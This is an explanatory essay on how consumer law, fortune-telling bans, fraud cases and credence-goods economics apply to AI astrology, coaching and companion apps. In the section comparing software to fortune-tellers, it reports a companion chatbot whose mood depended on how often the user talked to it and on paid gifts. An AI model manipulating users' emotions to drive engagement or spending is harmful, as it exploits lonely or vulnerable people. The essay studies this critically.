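# Consumer protection precedents for AI products that sell unverifiable personal insight

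## What these products sell and why buyers cannot check it

Personal-insight apps offer users statements about themselves, advice on how to live, or company. Many now run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply fluently to whatever a user types. The sellers are subject to ordinary consumer law, which governs what a business may say and do to get a customer's money. Fortune-tellers, astrologers and telephone psychics sold similar private statements about the buyer's character and future, and lawmakers and courts have argued since the eighteenth century over how to treat them.

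A buyer in either trade who is told they have untapped strength may feel that the description fits, but they have no source to check it against.

### A reading, a coach and a companion

An AI reading describes the user's personality or future, usually from a birth date or a short questionnaire. Co–Star, an astrology app launched in 2017, uses the birth date to calculate where the planets stood, then shows text about the user's character, relationships and day. In the App Store listing, the company credits the interpretation to "real human astrologers who collaborate with AI technology". *Does AI have a place in astrology?* (2026), an opinion piece in the student newspaper Daily Nexus, described much of the text as human-written lines that algorithms modify and move around, such as "Someone is disastrously in love with you." The download is free, but five questions to the stars cost $2.99,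 a subscription $8.99 a month, and a report on the year ahead $11.99. The company claims 30 million registered accounts, according to The Atlantic's *AI Astrology Is Getting a Little Too Personal*, while an outside analysis estimated that nearly 800,000 people used the app in a given month.

An AI coach gives advice on goals, habits and decisions over weeks or months. Purpose, which the self-help author Mark Manson co-founded, costs $19.99 a month or $149.99 a year. Purpose's *We're Reinventing Personal Growth* says that a new user answers some basic questions and that within minutes the app offers "life-changing insight and guidance". The app then tracks the user's progress and keeps the old conversations. Purpose's main sales page, *Life-Changing Insights, On Demand*, claims that the app "learns more about you in 10 minutes than your therapist does in weeks". In TechRadar's *I've never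 had a life coach, so I decided to get one*, a reviewer who tried the app described it in plainer terms, as a conversational mentor that responds to the user's thoughts with AI-generated answers.

A companion chatbot is an AI system that a company builds or markets to sustain a personal relationship with its user. The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017 and says the app has more than 42 million users. The user designs a character and talks with it by text, voice or video. The character remembers the people and plans the user mentions, and it starts conversations itself. In its App Store listing, Luka promises that Replika checks in "when it matters, not just when you open the app". Paid plans start at $79.99 a year, according to *Replika AI Companion*, a December 2026 entry in a software directory. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the US advocacy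 group Public Citizen, cites a count of at least 337 companion products earning revenue worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, and they learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give these examples and trace the classification to Phillip Nelson in 1970. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, a good or service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Their typical example was repair work. A driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer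 Specialists*, also mention taxi rides, because a passenger who doesn't know the city cannot tell whether the driver took a short route.

The distinction matters because it affects how buyers can discipline sellers. They can leave a bad coat on the rack or refuse to buy the same bad wine twice, but a driver who never finds out about the unnecessary part may go back to the same garage and recommend it to friends.

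Personal insight is largely a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) similarly argues that people who use a language model as their main source of expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. But the economic theory of credence goods is mostly about what sellers do with private knowledge, such as a mechanic's knowledge of whether the old part was broken. An astrologer who speaks of hidden strength may have no such knowledge to abuse, and may sincerely believe the reading. This matters in fraud law, where the question is whether the seller lied.

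A single reading can also be several kinds of good at once. The user can see the price before purchase and can tell by reading whether the text is fun or comforting, but cannot check whether it is true. Sellers find the word "entertainment" useful because it lets them, in effect, offer the reading as an experience good, which any customer can judge, while disclaiming its truth. Fate Systems' *Terms of Service* (2026), for an astrology app, contain a typical entertainment disclaimer, which states that the content is "for entertainment purposes only".

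### Sorting the claims on a sales page

Imagine an app, Lantern, that combines a personality reading with a chat adviser. Its sales page might carry the statements below.

| Statement | Can evidence show it to be false? |
|---|---|
| "You have strength you have never used." | No. Nothing would count as proof that the strength is missing. |
| "A turning point in love is close." | No, as long as it names no event and no date. |
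| "$9.99 a month, cancel any time." | Yes. The bill and the cancellation screen settle it. |
| "Written by astrologers with 20 years' practice." | Yes, but mostly from the company's own records. |
| "Designed by a licensed psychologist." | Yes, from a public register, if the page gives a name. |
| "Your chats stay private." | Yes, by tracing where the data go, which a user cannot do. |
| "Reduces anxiety in two weeks." | Yes, by a trial with many users. |

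The promises of hidden strength and a turning point are uncheckable claims, meaning that no available evidence can settle them for the buyer. The other statements are checkable claims, which evidence can show to be false, even if that evidence is in a company's files and the buyer will never see it.

A small change of wording can make a checkable statement uncheckable. On the Indian app Astrotalk, customers pay by the minute to consult human astrologers. Akshit Mishra's article in The Skeptic, *When fortune telling makes a fortune* (2026), describes a user who asked when she would marry. The astrologer answered that it would be after three years, but she was already married. If the astrologer had predicted a coming change in her love life instead, she could not have disproved it.

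Claims about who is giving the advice are easier to test than claims about the future. The astrology app Astroline offers chats with "live advisors", but the Daily Nexus writer thought they were obviously chatbots, including one named Ella-Louise with an alleged "21 years of practice". That is one customer's impression, but the company's records would show whether Ella-Louise is a real person. Vargas (2026) reports in *AI has come for the psychics' jobs and they are not happy* that some human psychics now advertise AI-free readings, presumably because they expect clients to care whether a reading comes from a person.

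Other claims are mixtures. On its sales page Purpose reports that over 41% of users, when asked, rate the app's value as "life-changing". A regulator could demand the survey and find out who answered it and what the options were. The survey would establish what users said, and leave open whether their lives had changed. (The same page invites visitors to hear from a few of these users, and then prints placeholder Latin where the testimonials belong.)

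Privacy promises can look vague and still be checkable. Luka's listing for Replika describes conversations as "private and not shared with any third parties". The directory entry *Replika AI Companion*, however, summarises the app's privacy policy of October 2026 as saying that outside AI providers generate the companion's replies. Both statements may be defensible, since privacy law often distinguishes a contractor that handles data for a company from an outsider that receives it for its own use. An investigator could settle the matter by tracing where the data goes and who uses it.

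A single user cannot test claims about the app's effect on them. Someone who feels less lonely in March than in January cannot know how they would have felt in March without the app. Researchers can test these claims by comparing people who use a companion with people who do something else. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that companions eased loneliness about as much as human interaction. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found lower well-being among users with few social ties who turned to companions for emotional support. Both results can be right, since an average benefit can hide harm to one group. So "reduces loneliness" is a checkable claim, but even a good study may not tell a particular buyer what the app will do for them.

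### The legal tools and who enforces them

Criminal fraud charges are the most severe option. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the seller deliberately deceived people to get their money. That is hard to prove about the reading itself if the seller believes in astrology, but much easier to prove about an adviser the seller invented. US prosecutors can also charge fraudulent inducement, which means obtaining money through a lie that matters to the buyer, even if the buyer receives something of value in return.

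Under US consumer law, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice, even if the seller did not intend to mislead anyone. Regulators judge the net impression, which is the overall message a consumer takes from an advertisement or product, including the fine print. They would therefore consider the disclaimer at the bottom of Lantern's page together with the headline above it.

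Under US law, a practice can be unfair without any false statement. It must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An AI companion that made no false claims could still fall under this rule if its design caused enough harm, though the regulator would have to prove the injury.

Sellers can defend vague praise as puffery if no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and "life-changing" on its own probably qualifies. Numbers and comparisons weaken the defence. Purpose's line about therapists is hard to classify because it names a rival and a length of time, which sounds like a measurement, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a mentor has learned about a person.

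Licensing laws reserve certain work or job titles for people with official permission. US states license psychologists but generally let anyone work as a life coach. In Britain the law protects titles such as "clinical psychologist", but anyone may call themselves a coach or a counsellor. This gives sellers a reason to avoid licensed work and protected titles. The company behind Purpose includes a passage headed "NOT THERAPY" in the app's App Store listing, where it also denies that the app is a medical, clinical or mental-health service. The same company announces a "revolution in mental health and personal growth" in *We're Reinventing Personal Growth*. A regulator weighing the net impression would consider both statements together.

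Finally, buyers can sue under contract law to recover their money without waiting for a regulator, though few will do so over $8.99. Depending on the country, a court may treat the agreement as void, or let the buyer cancel it, because the seller misrepresented the product, exploited the buyer's distress or promised something impossible.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive and unfair practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Federal and local prosecutors handle fraud, and state boards handle licences. In Britain, the main consumer regulator is the Competition and Markets Authority. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine traders for breaking consumer law without first going to court. Local Trading Standards officers bring smaller cases, and the Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry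 funds, rules on individual advertisements. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets common rules on misleading and aggressive selling. National authorities enforce these rules, and the European Commission coordinates cases that cross borders. In some countries, consumer associations and competitors can also take sellers to court.

### Fortune-telling as a precedent

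Regulators have often won cases against sellers of personal insight by challenging a checkable claim, such as the price, the author's identity or a promised result, rather than the insight itself. It is unclear whether that approach still works when software writes the reading, whether an entertainment disclaimer protects the seller, and what should change when a company can tune its product to keep the customer talking.

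Fortune-telling is a reasonable place to look for answers, partly because it is itself becoming an AI product. Yu (2026) reports in *Can AI-powered platforms like Tian Qi transform Chinese astrology?* that Sean Chan built Tian Qi, a Chinese astrology platform, in under two months and that it learned from real consultations. Some of the psychics in Vargas's article have been invited to train digital doubles, which would serve clients while the psychic is offline and earn the psychic a share of the revenue. The statements these systems sell are as personal and as hard to disprove as the ones they learned from.

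The comparison is weaker for coaches and companions. A coach may pass on sound advice from psychology, so a ban would deprive buyers of useful help, which a ban on palm-reading arguably would not. People who talk to a companion every night may be buying company rather than statements about themselves, so a false prediction is a poor model for what could go wrong.

Software also gives the seller more control over the customer's habits. A fortune-teller could keep a client coming back, but had to judge how to do it one client at a time. In January 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, described in *Replika* a chatbot whose mood depended partly on how often the user talked to it and how many gifts or coins, bought in the app, the user gave it. Luka, the company behind Replika, rebuilt the app in 2026, so that description may be out of date. The company says it designed Replika to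 complement human relationships, not replace them. Users can judge that claim only from their own conversations, while Luka could compare millions.

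## Bans on fortune-telling and the first entertainment exemptions, 1735 to 1981

### From witchcraft to pretence

Tudor law treated fortune-tellers as vagrants. Henry VIII issued two vagrancy laws in 1530, according to *Disorderly Persons* (2025), a history of fortune-telling bans in Distillations magazine. One targeted "outlandish people calling themselves Egyptians", the origin of the word "Gypsies", and the other idle people who claimed knowledge of palmistry or "other crafty science". Separate laws treated witchcraft as a real and dangerous power. The statute of James I, which appears in the National Archives' *An Act Against Witchcraft*, made it a crime to consult or feed an evil spirit, or to take a corpse from its grave for use in a charm.

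The Witchcraft Act 1735 ended prosecutions for witchcraft in Great Britain from June 1736, but made it a crime to pretend to use witchcraft, undertake to tell fortunes, or claim to find stolen goods through "occult or crafty Science". (Mysterious Britain has the full text online, misdated as *Witchcraft Act 1763*.) The penalty was a year in prison, with an hour in the pillory on a market day every quarter. Parliament's stated reason was that "ignorant Persons are frequently deluded and defrauded" by such pretences.

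That is a consumer-protection reason, and the Act dealt drastically with claims that could not be checked. Parliament in effect decided that nobody had these powers, so courts never needed to rule on whether a particular reading was true.

Under section 4 of the *Vagrancy Act 1824*, anyone who claimed to tell fortunes, or who used palmistry or some other "subtle Craft" to deceive people, counted as a rogue and vagabond. The Irish Statute Book's *Vagrancy Act, 1824* gives the penalty as up to three months with hard labour. The same section applied to people who slept in barns and had no visible means of support. The historian David Green reports in *Repeal of the 1824 Vagrancy Act* that the authorities eventually also prosecuted companies that sold astrological forecasts from offices or through newspapers. These companies are probably the closest parallel to an astrology app in the old case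 law. The last parts of the Act remained in force until 29 June 2026.

### The American bans and the character readers

American legislatures borrowed the English wording. *The Scrying Game*, by the law professor Christine Corcos (2017), quotes a New Jersey statute of 1799 that classed anyone who claimed skill in "physiognomy, palmistry, or like crafty science" as a disorderly person. Physiognomy is the reading of character from the face. The statute put paupers who returned to a town that had lawfully removed them in the same class. Pennsylvania had a similar law by 1861 and rewrote it in 1972.

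New York's ban also came from the 1824 Act, as a state judge explained in *Pellman v. Valentine* (1945). The judge quoted a 1915 opinion that the legislature had meant to signal "its disbelief in human power to prophesy human events". On that view, neither the method nor the fortune-teller's honesty mattered, and New York courts convicted sincere astrologers and palmists along with frauds.

The plaintiffs in *Pellman* read cabaret customers' characters from their palms or handwriting. The police commissioner had banned character reading in cabarets and revoked the plaintiffs' work permits. The judge held that a person who only reads character breaks no law, so the city could regulate the work but not prohibit it. The judge left for trial the question of whether the plaintiffs were really fortune-tellers "masquerading under a new name or label".

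By that rule, the imaginary app Lantern could lawfully have told New Yorkers "You have strength you have never used", while "A turning point in love is close" would have been risky. The distinction is odd for consumer protection, because New York banned predictions, which customers can sometimes see fail, but allowed praise that they can't check.

### Spiritualists on trial

Spiritualism, a religious movement that began in the United States in 1848, held that the dead communicate with the living, usually through a medium. Mediums, many of them women, charged for sittings and often spoke about the future, so prosecutors saw them as similar to fortune-tellers. According to Corcos, mediums spent decades arguing in American courts, often without success, that the First Amendment protected them as religious practitioners. The early statutes contained no exemption for clergy because it did not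 occur to legislators that anyone would prosecute a Protestant minister for discussing the future in a sermon.

Prosecutors could also avoid the question of whether spirits exist by charging mediums with other offences. In 1935 a New York court convicted a medium of practising medicine without a licence, after he admitted impersonating a ghost to "massage" an undercover policewoman.

The most famous British case is that of Helen Duncan, a Scottish medium whom police arrested at a séance in Portsmouth in January 1944. An Old Bailey jury convicted her under the 1735 Act, and she served a nine-month prison sentence. According to the reference entry *Witchcraft Act 1735*, her followers often contend that the authorities had another motive. In the usual version, military officers feared she would reveal secrets before the D-Day landings.

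Duncan was convicted of pretending to conjure spirits, not of witchcraft, though people still call her one of Britain's last convicted witches. According to a commentary reproduced in Atmostfear Entertainment's *The Supernatural Trials Concerning the Witchcraft Act, 1735*, the trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice both explained this distinction carefully, but the public ignored them.

A few months later the same judge, Sir Gerald Dodson, tried Jane Yorke, an elderly medium who had warned a grieving woman that her husband might be killed too. Yorke charged nothing for her séances, but the Law Gazette reports that the audience dropped coins in a bowl set out for them. Dodson fined her £5, saying the law had to protect women who came to her in bereavement "to get some spurious comfort". That rationale treats false comfort as an injury in itself, apart from any loss of money, which is closer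 to present worries about companion chatbots than anything in the 1735 Act.

### Ballard and the test of sincerity

In 1944 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Ballard*, which concerned how far a fraud trial may go into religious claims. Guy Ballard had led the "I Am" movement with his wife Edna and son Donald. He had died by the time of the case, and prosecutors charged the surviving leaders with using the mail to defraud. The indictment listed 18 false statements, including that an "ascended master" called Saint Germain spoke through Guy Ballard and that the family had healed hundreds of people. It alleged that the Ballards knew they were all false.

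The trial judge told the jurors to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed what they taught, not whether Jesus had really come down and dictated the group's writings. He told them to acquit if the defendants were sincere and to convict if they had only used the teachings to get money, and the jury convicted.

A federal appeals court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that to prove a scheme to defraud by false statements, prosecutors had to show that at least some of the 18 statements were untrue.

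The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that the First Amendment bars a jury from deciding whether religious doctrines are true. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," he wrote. He reasoned that if a jury could test the Ballards' miracles, another could test those of the New Testament.

The majority in *Ballard* held that a jury may not judge the truth of a religious claim. Lawyers often describe the case as also holding that a jury may judge the speaker's sincerity, but the majority sent it back to the appeals court without ruling on whether the judge had been right to put good faith to the jury. The sincerity rule became established later, partly through *United States v. Seeger*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on conscientious objectors, which held that a belief's truth is not open to question but that whether a person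 truly holds it is.

The dissenting justices disagreed with one another about sincerity. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, joined by two colleagues, would have restored the convictions, because "the state of one's mind is a fact" about which a person can lie. Stone also thought some spiritual claims include ordinary factual claims. If a defendant claimed to have shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a named day, prosecutors should be free to prove that the defendant had never been there.

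Justice Robert Jackson would have thrown out the whole case. He reasoned that the best evidence that people are lying about an event is that it never happened, so a jury barred from considering whether it happened can't reliably judge what the defendant believed. He also thought that followers who drew comfort from the movement had probably received what they paid for. But he would have allowed a fraud case against a preacher who collected money to build a church and spent it on himself.

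Stone and Jackson would both have let prosecutors pursue a claim that could be checked, though they disagreed about almost everything else in the case. The Ballards' products included phonograph records that supposedly helped buyers towards salvation, and the indictment alleged that the defendants knew the records were "man-made". Who made a record can be a factual question even though its power to bring salvation is a religious one. An AI company that advertises readings by human astrologers raises much the same question about who produced them.

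### Sincerity when software writes the reading

The Ballards could tell a jury what they believed. When a language model writes a reading, usually no employee has seen the text, so no person has believed or disbelieved it. The model is not the defendant, whatever its inner states, so a court would have to look at what people in the company knew and intended.

If Lantern's founder believes that the planets shape character, and the app passes the user's birth chart to the model as promised, the founder resembles an honest astrologer who uses a computer. But if the engineers dropped the chart months ago because users liked the readings just as well without it, and managers kept advertising "based on your chart", the advertisement is a lie about the product, and the company's own code and messages could prove it. Jackson's problem of guessing at a private state of mind is much smaller here, because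 product teams tend to write things down.

The hardest case is a company in which nobody cares whether the readings are true. Managers test two versions and keep the one that sells more subscriptions. In civil fraud, courts have long treated a factual statement made with reckless disregard for its truth much like a lie, so the company's indifference may not protect it. Criminal intent is harder to prove. American courts generally attribute employees' knowledge to their company, but they disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what different employees knew to prove an intent to defraud.

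*Ballard* may not help such a company much. It protects religious belief, and most sellers of personality readings and coaching do not claim to teach a religion. Sincerity also matters less under US deception law, which does not depend on intent.

### The entertainment exemptions

After the 1944 trials, British Spiritualists campaigned against the old laws, and Parliament replaced the 1735 Act with the *Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951*, which lasted until 2008. The new Act made it an offence to claim, "with intent to deceive", to act as a medium or to have powers such as telepathy or clairvoyance. It was a separate offence to use "any fraudulent device" while making such a claim. Prosecutors had to prove that the person acted for reward, and in England and Wales they needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The maximum sentence was two years in prison.

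Honest mediums who used no trickery were now safe from prosecution. The Act also exempted "anything done solely for the purpose of entertainment". This protected stage magicians, whose audiences had come to enjoy a trick. Mind-reading acts depend on hidden devices, so without the exemption a magician who sold tickets could have committed the second offence at every performance.

New Zealand kept the British design in section 16 of its Summary Offences Act 1981. The section applies to people who claim psychic powers for reward and either intend to deceive or use a fraudulent device. Like the British law, it exempts anything done solely for entertainment.

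New York had exempted magicians and mentalists (performers who appear to read minds) in 1949, two years before Britain, as long as they took no personal fee. The present law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 165.35 Fortune telling*, makes it a misdemeanour to take payment for telling fortunes, or for offering answers and advice on personal matters "by claimed or pretended use of occult powers". It exempts anyone who does this, even for a fee, in a "show or exhibition" meant "solely" to entertain or amuse.

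The two models treat an honest believer very differently.

| Person paid for the session | Britain, 1951 Act | New York, section 165.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium who believes in the messages | No offence, unless using a fraudulent device | Offence |
| Medium who is faking | Offence | Offence |
| Mind-reader in a stage show | Exempt | Exempt |

New York's rule gives believers a reason to misdescribe their work. Jesse Bravo, an investment banker who also worked as a medium, told clients that readings were for "entertainment only" because the law required him to. "It's a little insulting," Bravo said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Psychics say laws unfair to believers*. "I believe in what I do." A medium like Bravo could have cited sincere belief as a defense against a fraud charge, but that belief is also evidence that the reading was not solely entertainment.

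### New York's wording applied to a tarot app

Suppose Lantern adds a tarot feature. The user pays $4.99 and types a question, the app draws three cards at random, and a language model explains what they mean for the user. The sales page promises that "the cards know what is coming". The terms of service include an entertainment disclaimer.

The law applies to "a person", which in New York's penal code can include a corporation, so the company could be the defendant. The $4.99 is a fee. A free version would be a less clear case, but the law also covers compensation that a seller "indirectly solicits or receives", so it might cover a free reading that leads to a subscription.

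Next, prosecutors would have to show either that Lantern claims to tell fortunes or that it offers advice through occult powers. "You will hear from an old love by spring" is a fortune in the ordinary sense. If the model described only the user's character, *Pellman* would help the company, although the judge in that case was interpreting the older statute. Few companies could promise that a chatbot asked about the future will never go from describing character to making predictions.

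Whether a company claims occult powers depends mostly on its advertising. "The cards know what is coming" sounds like such a claim, and the word "pretended" means that the company need not believe it. If the page read "AI-written reflections on traditional card meanings", the company would be claiming only to use software and a deck of cards. Traditional card images do not by themselves make a computer's advice fortune-telling.

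Lantern's lawyers would then turn to the exemption. A private chat does not look much like a "show or exhibition", which suggests a performer and an audience. The lawyers could answer that a tarot reading is itself a performance. *Disorderly Persons* describes a reading its writer paid for in Pennsylvania, which felt partly like "a personalized theater performance". A fortune-teller in a video game would fit the exemption more easily, because the game is already a show.

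The word "solely" is the bigger obstacle. A user who asks whether to leave a marriage probably wants guidance, and a company that sends a reminder to consult the cards before big decisions invites that use. The statute does not specify whether the seller's or the customer's purpose counts. Either way, a disclaimer is only evidence of purpose, and the rest of the product could contradict it.

A Brooklyn magistrate rejected far more prominent disclaimers in *People v. Rosenberg* (1957). In November 1956 a policewoman ordered a sandwich and tea in a tearoom, then had her cards read. The menu and a sign on the wall both said that readings were for fun. She also signed a slip agreeing that the future cannot be predicted and that she accepted the reading "solely and only for my entertainment and amusement". The reading was supposedly free, but the magistrate found the $1.50 price of the sandwich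 and tea suspicious, and the policewoman had added 50 cents to a plate beside the reader that already held 50 cents. He convicted the reader and dismissed the signed slip as "self-created immunity".

*Rosenberg* would not settle Lantern's case, because it is a magistrate's decision under the older law, whose exemption covered only magicians and mentalists working without a fee. But its reasoning applies fairly well, and customers are much more likely to miss a line in Lantern's terms of service than a slip they have to sign. If Lantern kept its present sales page, the disclaimer would probably fail. Removing the prediction and the claim that the cards know things from that page would protect the company better. The free-speech challenges of later decades could defeat the charge altogether.

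### Who the police arrested

Figures on enforcement are scarce, and the bans seem to have gone unused for long periods. An old survey of English statutes in the Maryland State Archives found "no instance of a prosecution" under the last part of the 1735 Act, which contained the ban on pretence. Enforcement often came in sweeps. In October 1858 the mayor of New York had police arrest a dozen women for telling fortunes, according to Distillations. In 2007 Philadelphia officials closed 16 shops in three days.

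*Disorderly Persons* argues that these laws target a type of person rather than a practice. The evidence is strong for the early period, when statutes named "Egyptians" and "Gypsies" and grouped fortune-tellers with beggars. Pennsylvania's current law bans predictions for gain from "the inspection of the head or hands". Read literally, that would cover a dermatologist examining a mole, but it is commonly understood that police would apply it to a certain type of person. The evidence is thinner for recent decades. Most fortune-tellers are women, and the trade is an important source of income in Romani communities, so even an impartial ban would fall mainly on these groups, which is a drawback whatever the motives of the people enforcing it.

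A largely unenforced law can also do harm. In October 2023 the police chief of Hanover, Pennsylvania, warned a tarot reader that the work was illegal under such a law. Another tarot reader told the Sun-Gazette, in *Police department's warning sparks debate about tarot cards* (2023), that the news "makes me wonder if I still want to work in this industry". The plaintiff in *Rios v. Martin* (2025), a federal challenge to the law, alleged that Hanover would not promise to leave the law unenforced.

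Theft law could do most of what the bans did against serious fraud, and do it better. In 2009 police on Long Island arrested Tiffany Evans after the price of a $25 reading rose to more than $1,000. According to Ryan Shaffer's *Entertainment, Fakery, and Ambiguity*, she allegedly told the client of a curse, offered to lift it for $1,250, and took $600 for a small stone and a bag of unknown liquid. Prosecutors added three counts of fortune-telling to charges of attempted grand larceny and fraudulent accosting. Shaffer blames the entertainment exemption for letting psychics trade openly, and would allow readings only from people who had predicted the future under controlled conditions. This would amount to a ban, since nobody is likely to pass such a test.

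Prosecutors usually charge larger cases as grand larceny. *Fraud or Faith*, a law review article on New York prosecutions, identifies proving intent as the main difficulty. A Manhattan jury convicted the psychic Sylvia Mitchell of taking tens of thousands of dollars from two clients, partly by having them give her large sums "to hold". Her lawyer argued that her psychic efforts were sincere and that nobody had disproved them. The jurors could decide whether she had stolen the money without settling whether negative energy exists.

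In January 2026 the New York state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced *Senate Bill S8682* (2026), which would have written this approach into law. It would have repealed section 165.35 and let the attorney general act against psychics who knowingly made false statements of fact to get money, or who threatened supernatural harm to clients who did not pay. Good-faith readings would have been lawful even if they were not presented as entertainment. The amended version, *Senate Bill 8682-A* (2026), drops the new protections and keeps only the repeal. It was still in committee in June 2026.

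## The economics of goods that buyers cannot judge, 1970 to 2026

### Two kinds of ignorance

The old bans assumed that fortune-tellers had nothing real to sell. Economists began studying the buyer's problem in trades such as car repair and medicine, where the service is real but the customer still can't tell whether it was the right one.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good to Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification and studied how much cheating would persist in a market for such goods. The answer depends partly on how busy the seller is. A mechanic with no customers waiting is tempted to do unnecessary repairs, while one with a queue is tempted to bill for repairs that never happened. By that logic, a company selling an app is nearly always in the idle mechanic's position, tempted to sell services the customer doesn't need,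 because one more reading or hour of chat costs it very little to provide.

Economists have since applied the term "credence good" to two situations. In one, as with the needless car part, the customer can observe the result but does not know what was needed. In the other, customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. In a 2011 paper, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter give the example of dolphin-safe tuna, which tastes like any other tuna.

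Advertising that a human wrote the reading is like putting a dolphin-friendly label on tuna, since the customer may see no difference in the text. It is harder to judge whether the reading is true than to judge the car or the tuna, because the customer never sees a result.

### What an expert gains by cheating

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model covers credence goods of the repair kind. A customer has a minor or major problem but does not know which. The expert diagnoses it, then chooses a treatment and a bill. The cheap treatment fixes only a minor problem, while the expensive one fixes either.

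The expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to someone with a major problem, which leaves it unsolved. Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment to someone who needed only the cheap one. Overcharging means providing the cheap treatment but billing for the expensive one.

In the 2011 experiment, a solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer and an unsolved one was worth nothing. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. Half of all customers had a major problem. Customers and experts who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points each. In the basic version of the experiment, experts most often posted a price of 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one.

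| Customer's problem | What the expert does | Expert's profit | Customer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Cheap treatment, bills 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, bills 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 |
| Minor | Expensive treatment, bills 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Expensive treatment, bills 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Major | Cheap treatment, bills 6 (undertreatment) | 4 | −6 |
| Major | Cheap treatment, bills 8 (undertreatment and overcharging) | 6 | −8 |

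An honest expert earns an average of 3 points per customer, and customers also gain 3 points each on average. An expert who always provides the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one earns 6 points on every customer, while customers lose 3 points each on average.

Customers who foresee this will stay away. If they expect the cheap treatment every time, they have an even chance of a solution worth 10 points, so a visit is worth 5 points before they pay. Staying home gives them 1.6 points, so they will pay at most 3.4, or 3 because prices are whole numbers. At that price the expert makes a profit of 1 point, less than the 1.6 from not trading. On these assumptions the market collapses, although honest trade would have left both sides better off.

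The theory offers two remedies. The first is liability, which requires the expert to solve the customer's problem. Selfish experts will still bill everyone for the expensive treatment, but customers can accept a price of 8 because they are sure of a solution and keep 2 points. The expert's costs average 4, which leaves a profit of 4. The bills are often false, but overcharging transfers points from the customer to the expert without reducing the total.

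Verifiability means that the customer can see which treatment the expert provided and pays only for that one, which rules out overcharging. But at prices of 6 and 8, the expert earns 4 points from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one, which is a reason to undertreat. In theory, the expert should charge 6 and 10 instead, because the profit is then 4 either way and there is no reason to give the wrong treatment. Customers would still average 2 points, so in theory letting them see the treatment works as well as holding the expert responsible for the result.

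### What happened in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 students, who played 16 rounds for money in groups of four customers and four experts. The experimenters switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in all 16 combinations. The table gives the results without reputation or competition.

| Rule | Customers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Possible gains from trade achieved | Customer's average points |
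|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 81% | 2.37 |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, while verifiability had almost no effect. Without liability, customers earned less on average than the 1.6 points they could have had by never trading. But with liability, the average price paid rose from 7.08 to 7.77, and experts overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could.

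Verifiability failed partly because experts set prices that gave them the same profit from either treatment in only about 4% of cases. Even then, they often gave the wrong treatment. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the expert earns 2 points either way. The customer gains 6 points if the expert treats a minor problem honestly, but only 2, the same as the expert, if the expert uses the expensive treatment. Some experts seem to have preferred wasting resources to letting the customer earn more than they did.

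Some experts also behaved better than the theory assumes. With no rules, 27% gave the right treatment in every round, which helps explain why the market did not collapse.

### Taxi drivers, dentists and repair shops

Researchers have found similar cheating outside the laboratory, mostly by sending in undercover customers. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews these audits. In Athens, research assistants took 348 taxi rides posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as English-speaking foreigners. About 45% of drivers took at least a short detour. Passengers who seemed not to know the city got detours about twice as long as the locals'. Overcharging rose from 6% to 22% when the passenger also seemed unfamiliar with the fare system.

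In Switzerland, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In Austria, computer repair shops charged about €70 on average, and over 80% more when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay.

Life insurance in India may be the closest parallel to an advice app because customers there buy a recommendation rather than a repair. Agents recommended a suitable policy as little as 5% of the time and tended to favour products that paid them higher commissions. Customers who seemed to know about insurance got better advice.

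In the taxi and insurance studies, sellers used an accent or a few questions to judge how much the customer knew. An app that keeps months of conversation has far better evidence of who is gullible, lonely or careless with money. Many ordinary tradespeople in the audits used the weaker clues, but the audits don't show that app companies use their evidence this way.

### Reputation and second opinions

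App sellers can most easily point to reputation as a remedy, since every app store displays ratings. Reputation did little in the 2011 experiment. With no other rules in place, letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that the chance to build reputations may even have made customers too trusting.

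Reputation had a large effect in earlier experiments on experience goods, where customers always discovered bad quality and could therefore learn something from a seller's reputation. In the credence-goods game, however, a customer with a minor problem could never find out that the same expert would have undertreated a major one.

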